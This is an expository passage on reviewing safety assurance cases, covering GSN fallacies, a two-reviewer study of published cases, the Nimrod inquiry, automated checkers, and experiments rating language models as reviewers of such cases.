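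| Jumping ahead | Top goal: "Interlocks fitted to machinery" | Top goal: the risk from the hazard has been reduced. The interlocks go further down | No |
| Strategy about the design | "Interlocks used" | "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks" | Yes, from the opening words |
| Load-bearing strategy | "Argument over the bulb, the switch and the wiring, which are the only parts that matter" | Move the claim about the parts into a goal | Rarely |
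| Leap of faith between claims | "Press is acceptably safe" rests directly on a safety cage around the drive machinery | Add a goal in between: the hazard of trapped hands is sufficiently mitigated | No |
| Leap of faith to evidence | "Requirement 6.3 (Defence in Depth) has been met" rests directly on "Plant design" | Add goals that explain how the design provides defence in depth | No |

GSN allows an arrow from any goal to another goal or to a solution, so both leaps of faith are correct GSN. A program could reject "Interlocks fitted to machinery" for its grammar, but changing it to "Interlocks are fitted to the machinery" would fix the grammar without removing the leap of faith.

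The repairs also need judgement, because no rule determines when a step in the argument is small enough. In SCSC's repaired diagram, the cage supports the claim that the hazard of trapped hands is sufficiently mitigated. This step is smaller than the original one, but a reviewer could still ask whether an operator can reach through the cage or take it off.

In the fourth step, SCSC asks reviewers to consider several possible weaknesses. Two pieces of evidence may look independent but start from the same flawed model of the system. A claim may be too narrow to be useful, such as "The system is safe on Tuesdays". Reviewers should name the specific weakness, because "lack of coverage" is more useful to an author than "insufficient argument".

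### What two reviewers found in three real cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in published safety cases. Holloway, who wrote the example about Tim's driving, was one of the colleagues. By 2006 they had found eight public cases, and they chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of them read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

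| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Air traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many of the faults were irrelevant premises. In the first case, four premises support a claim that there is enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight crews' training design. Three of them state only that someone has specified parts of the training, which does not show that the training is good. In the second case, both reviewers objected to an argument that the airspace is safe because each region is safe. The argument leaves out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft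 to a controller in the next. Assurance 2.0 would require a sideclaim that safety carries over from the regions to the whole, and the handover would be an obvious defeater.

Only 8 of the 45 faults were on both reviewers' lists, partly because the first case repeats one weak inference many times and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even without that category of fault, the reviewers found 13 faults in the first case, and none was on both lists. Each reviewer found two examples of misleading language, and all four were different. A single careful reviewer can therefore miss many faults, even in nine pages.

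The study shows that such faults occur in real cases. It cannot show how common they are, because Greenwell and colleagues expected to find fallacies, the sample was small and not random, and both airspace cases were preliminary. They assessed the reasoning, not the safety of the systems. The prose case did best, and both reviewers found it the most compelling, but one good document is not evidence that prose is better than GSN.

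They then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. One is arguing from ignorance, as when an author claims that the hazard list is complete because nobody has evidence of other hazards. The same argument is acceptable if the author can point to a thorough search that found none. This distinction can be hard to apply. Reviewer A marked a passage in the waste case as arguing from ignorance, but the two reviewers later agreed that it was sound. The researchers planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the list makes reviewers more accurate.

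### Do the diagrams help readers, and do the cases help safety?

Researchers could test whether diagrams help by giving one group of readers a GSN diagram and another group the same argument in prose, then counting the planted errors each group finds. Such results are hard to find for GSN or CAE. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases.

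Research on other diagrams gives some reason for caution. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that, in experiments, master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams made of icons. They thought that text labels might make the diagrams easier to understand. GSN nodes contain whole sentences, so this result may not apply to them.

The literature on whether assurance cases work as a whole is larger, but most of it is weak evidence. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In 2017, Rinehart and co-authors collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. According to Habli and colleagues, the 2017 findings come entirely from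 existing literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which people described their own experience. Such interviews are weak evidence because engineers who have spent months on a safety case may believe it was worthwhile even if it did not improve safety.

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They have no obvious reason to be harsh, since all three work at the University of York, where GSN began, and Habli and Hawkins contributed to the GSN standard. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless, and they point out that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence because their effectiveness is very hard to measure. Researchers struggle to get data they can share, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same work twice to compare two methods. Habli and colleagues think the most useful question is whether the money would do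 more good elsewhere, for example in following detailed standards written for one industry.

### The Nimrod criticism

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's inquiry calls the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers", in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *The Nimrod Review*.

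Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, later summarized what had gone wrong. The documents were too long, obscurely written and so detailed that people lost sight of what mattered. The military routinely outsourced the work to industry, the people who operated the aircraft had too little say, auditors checked only the process, and everyone assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". The inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably to direct attention to what could go wrong.

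Defenders of safety cases can reply that people misused a sound method. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, comes close to this view. It concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of engineering and operations, and it repeats the inquiry's advice, including that a case should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown".

Most of Haddon-Cave's list supports this reply. A different notation would not have brought the aircraft's operators into the discussion or made the auditors look beyond the process. But notation still matters somewhat. GSN lets an author leave the completeness of the hazard list as an assumption. A required sideclaim would at least have prompted someone to ask how the team had looked for fire hazards, though a complacent team could have answered badly. SCSC's decision to add symbols for challenges also suggests that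 its members thought the notation could do more.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made a broader criticism, in a passage quoted in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. She writes that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. This comparison is hard to interpret because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, and regulators may demand safety cases where the danger is greatest.

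### Checking structure and vocabulary

*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) translates the GSN standard into an ontology, a description of concepts and their relations that software can reason about. The ontology has 58 rules, and an engineer can query it to find which goals at the bottom of an argument have no solution, or which solutions are more than 180 days old. The second query could be valuable because evidence goes out of date without any visible change in the diagram.

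One of the rules goes too far if read literally, because it makes a claim "not true" whenever an attached assumption is not true. If the claim that a press is safe assumes that all operators have been trained on it, and one of them has not, the press may still be safe. "Unsupported" would describe the claim better.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues tested whether the ontology works as intended, but they did not measure how many faults it finds and give no accuracy score. The software found no contradictions in a representative example, and the team turned 15 typical questions from engineers, domain experts and auditors into working queries. The software does not check what the sentences in the nodes mean, so it would not flag the leap from the safety cage to the safe press.

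*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* presents a method that also checks some of the wording. ASP is answer set programming, the kind of logic programming that s(CASP) uses. The person writing a case records each statement as a property of an object in an environment, such as "fit for purpose", "ArduCopter software" and "intended environment". A language model can suggest these entries, though in 2024 this support was limited. People then write rules about the subject, for example that nothing can be both safe and hazardous.

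The worked example is a single assurance case about ArduCopter, open-source software for drones. The researchers defined six properties to check, including consistency, completeness and the correct use of templates. One rule required every assessment of the drone to be complete, and the checking software flagged the security assessment as incomplete. The researchers also report positive feedback from people who tried the method on avionics and nuclear cases, but they don't say how many faults the method found or missed.

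The case for Tim's driving shows the limits of this approach. Suppose a testimonial praises Tim but mentions a minor incident on the road, while a claim in the case states that Tim has had no accidents. A person who reads the testimonial may notice the conflict. The logic program can find it only if someone has entered the incident as a fact and written a rule that such an incident counts as an accident. By then, people have already made most of the judgement. The software is more useful when the case changes, because it can reapply the same rules to hundreds of nodes, which would tire a human reviewer.

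### Language models as reviewers

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, wanted software to look for fallacies because manual review needs expensive experts. Language models can now attempt this without anyone first translating the case into logic. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash four GSN cases written as structured text. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of SCSC's four steps and three prompt styles, producing 960 reviews in total.

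One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The table compares the usefulness ratings for the second step, which covers form, and the fourth, which covers whether the argument is convincing. The models had step-by-step instructions but no worked example.

| Model | Checking form | Criticizing the argument |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.55 | 2.70 |
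| GPT-4.1 | 1.85 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4o | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.20 | 3.55 |

All four models were more useful for checking form, but they made mistakes that a short conventional program would avoid. A case for an infusion pump contains several pairs of goals with the same label. GPT-4.1 listed all the duplicates in one review, but none of the models did so reliably. In another review, Gemini reported that two goals labelled G3 lacked support, although one of them had it. The models also missed some goals that the author had left undeveloped. A team should use ordinary software to check for duplicate labels and missing support, because it gives the same correct answer every time.

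The ratings for criticism are harder to interpret because there is no agreed list of the faults in these cases. Yu and colleagues therefore could not calculate how many real problems a model missed or how many of its objections were wrong. A review can seem useful and still overlook the most dangerous gap. The models also scored the quality of the cases, but their agreement with each other was close to chance. Some of their complaints were about documents the researchers had not given them, which is a fault of the set-up rather than of the models' reasoning.

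All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find. Researchers would still need cases with known faults to measure how well a stronger model performs.

### Predicting arrows and authors

Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, trained neural networks on diagrams of 46 assurance cases written by people and 217 written by GPT-4o. In the first task, a network had to predict whether an arrow joins two nodes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best network trained only on human cases scored 0.855, although the figure in the abstract is about 0.76. Networks trained only on GPT-4o's cases scored at most 0.667 on human ones.

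Such a network could flag an arrow that an author forgot. However, it learns which arrows authors usually draw, whether or not they are justified. If unjustified arrows are common in the training cases, the network will learn to predict them.

The second task was to tell whether a person or GPT-4o had written a case. The best networks were right about 97% of the time (70 of 72 cases), but GPT-4o wrote 61 of those cases, so always answering "machine" would have been right 85% of the time. The human cases also differ from GPT-4o's in format, since 39 of the 46 come from one set of drone requirements and use a simple tree, whereas all of GPT-4o's are in GSN. The researchers had GPT-4o add the arrows to its cases afterwards, and they acknowledge that the networks may have learned to recognize the results of that prompt. They present the method as a way to flag cases for closer inspection, not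 as a measure of quality. Even a network that worked perfectly would not flag a badly argued case written by a person.

### Can language models propose defeaters?

Yu and colleagues mention three studies from 2024, led by Viger, Gohar and Shahandashti, in which GPT models proposed defeaters. The measures of success included how coherent, useful or reasonable the proposals were. The more recent experiment by Yu and colleagues also tested this ability, using prompts for the fourth step that asked the models for defeaters.

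One of DeepSeek-R1's proposed objections concerns the part of Baidu's self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. The safety case uses the same test logs to support two goals. The objection is that the logs may not be enough for both goals if they do not fully cover both design and operation. The question matters to a reviewer, but the objection is conditional because the model had not been given the logs. Assurance 2.0 would class it as a doubt, which someone with access to the logs has to investigate.

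A program can count arrows to find that two goals share one piece of evidence, since this is a matter of form. Deciding whether the logs are good enough for both goals requires judging a justification. A language model that can read the logs may be able to help with this too, but the ratings by Yu and colleagues do not measure whether its judgments are correct.

Wrong proposals also create work, because under the rules of Assurance 2.0 a single open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. If a model adds fifty weak doubts, the team has to refute all fifty. Yu and colleagues warn that sorting through the output could make a case more expensive, and that people might rely on the model instead of reviewing the case thoroughly. They also cite a 2025 critical review by Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that more research was needed before anyone could say whether language models can do assurance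 work.

A more informative experiment would plant known faults in otherwise good cases, perhaps one from each of the seven categories in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Researchers could then compare how many faults each model and the human reviewers found, and how many false alarms they raised. Even a model that did well might not make systems safer if engineers stopped looking for problems themselves. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system better.
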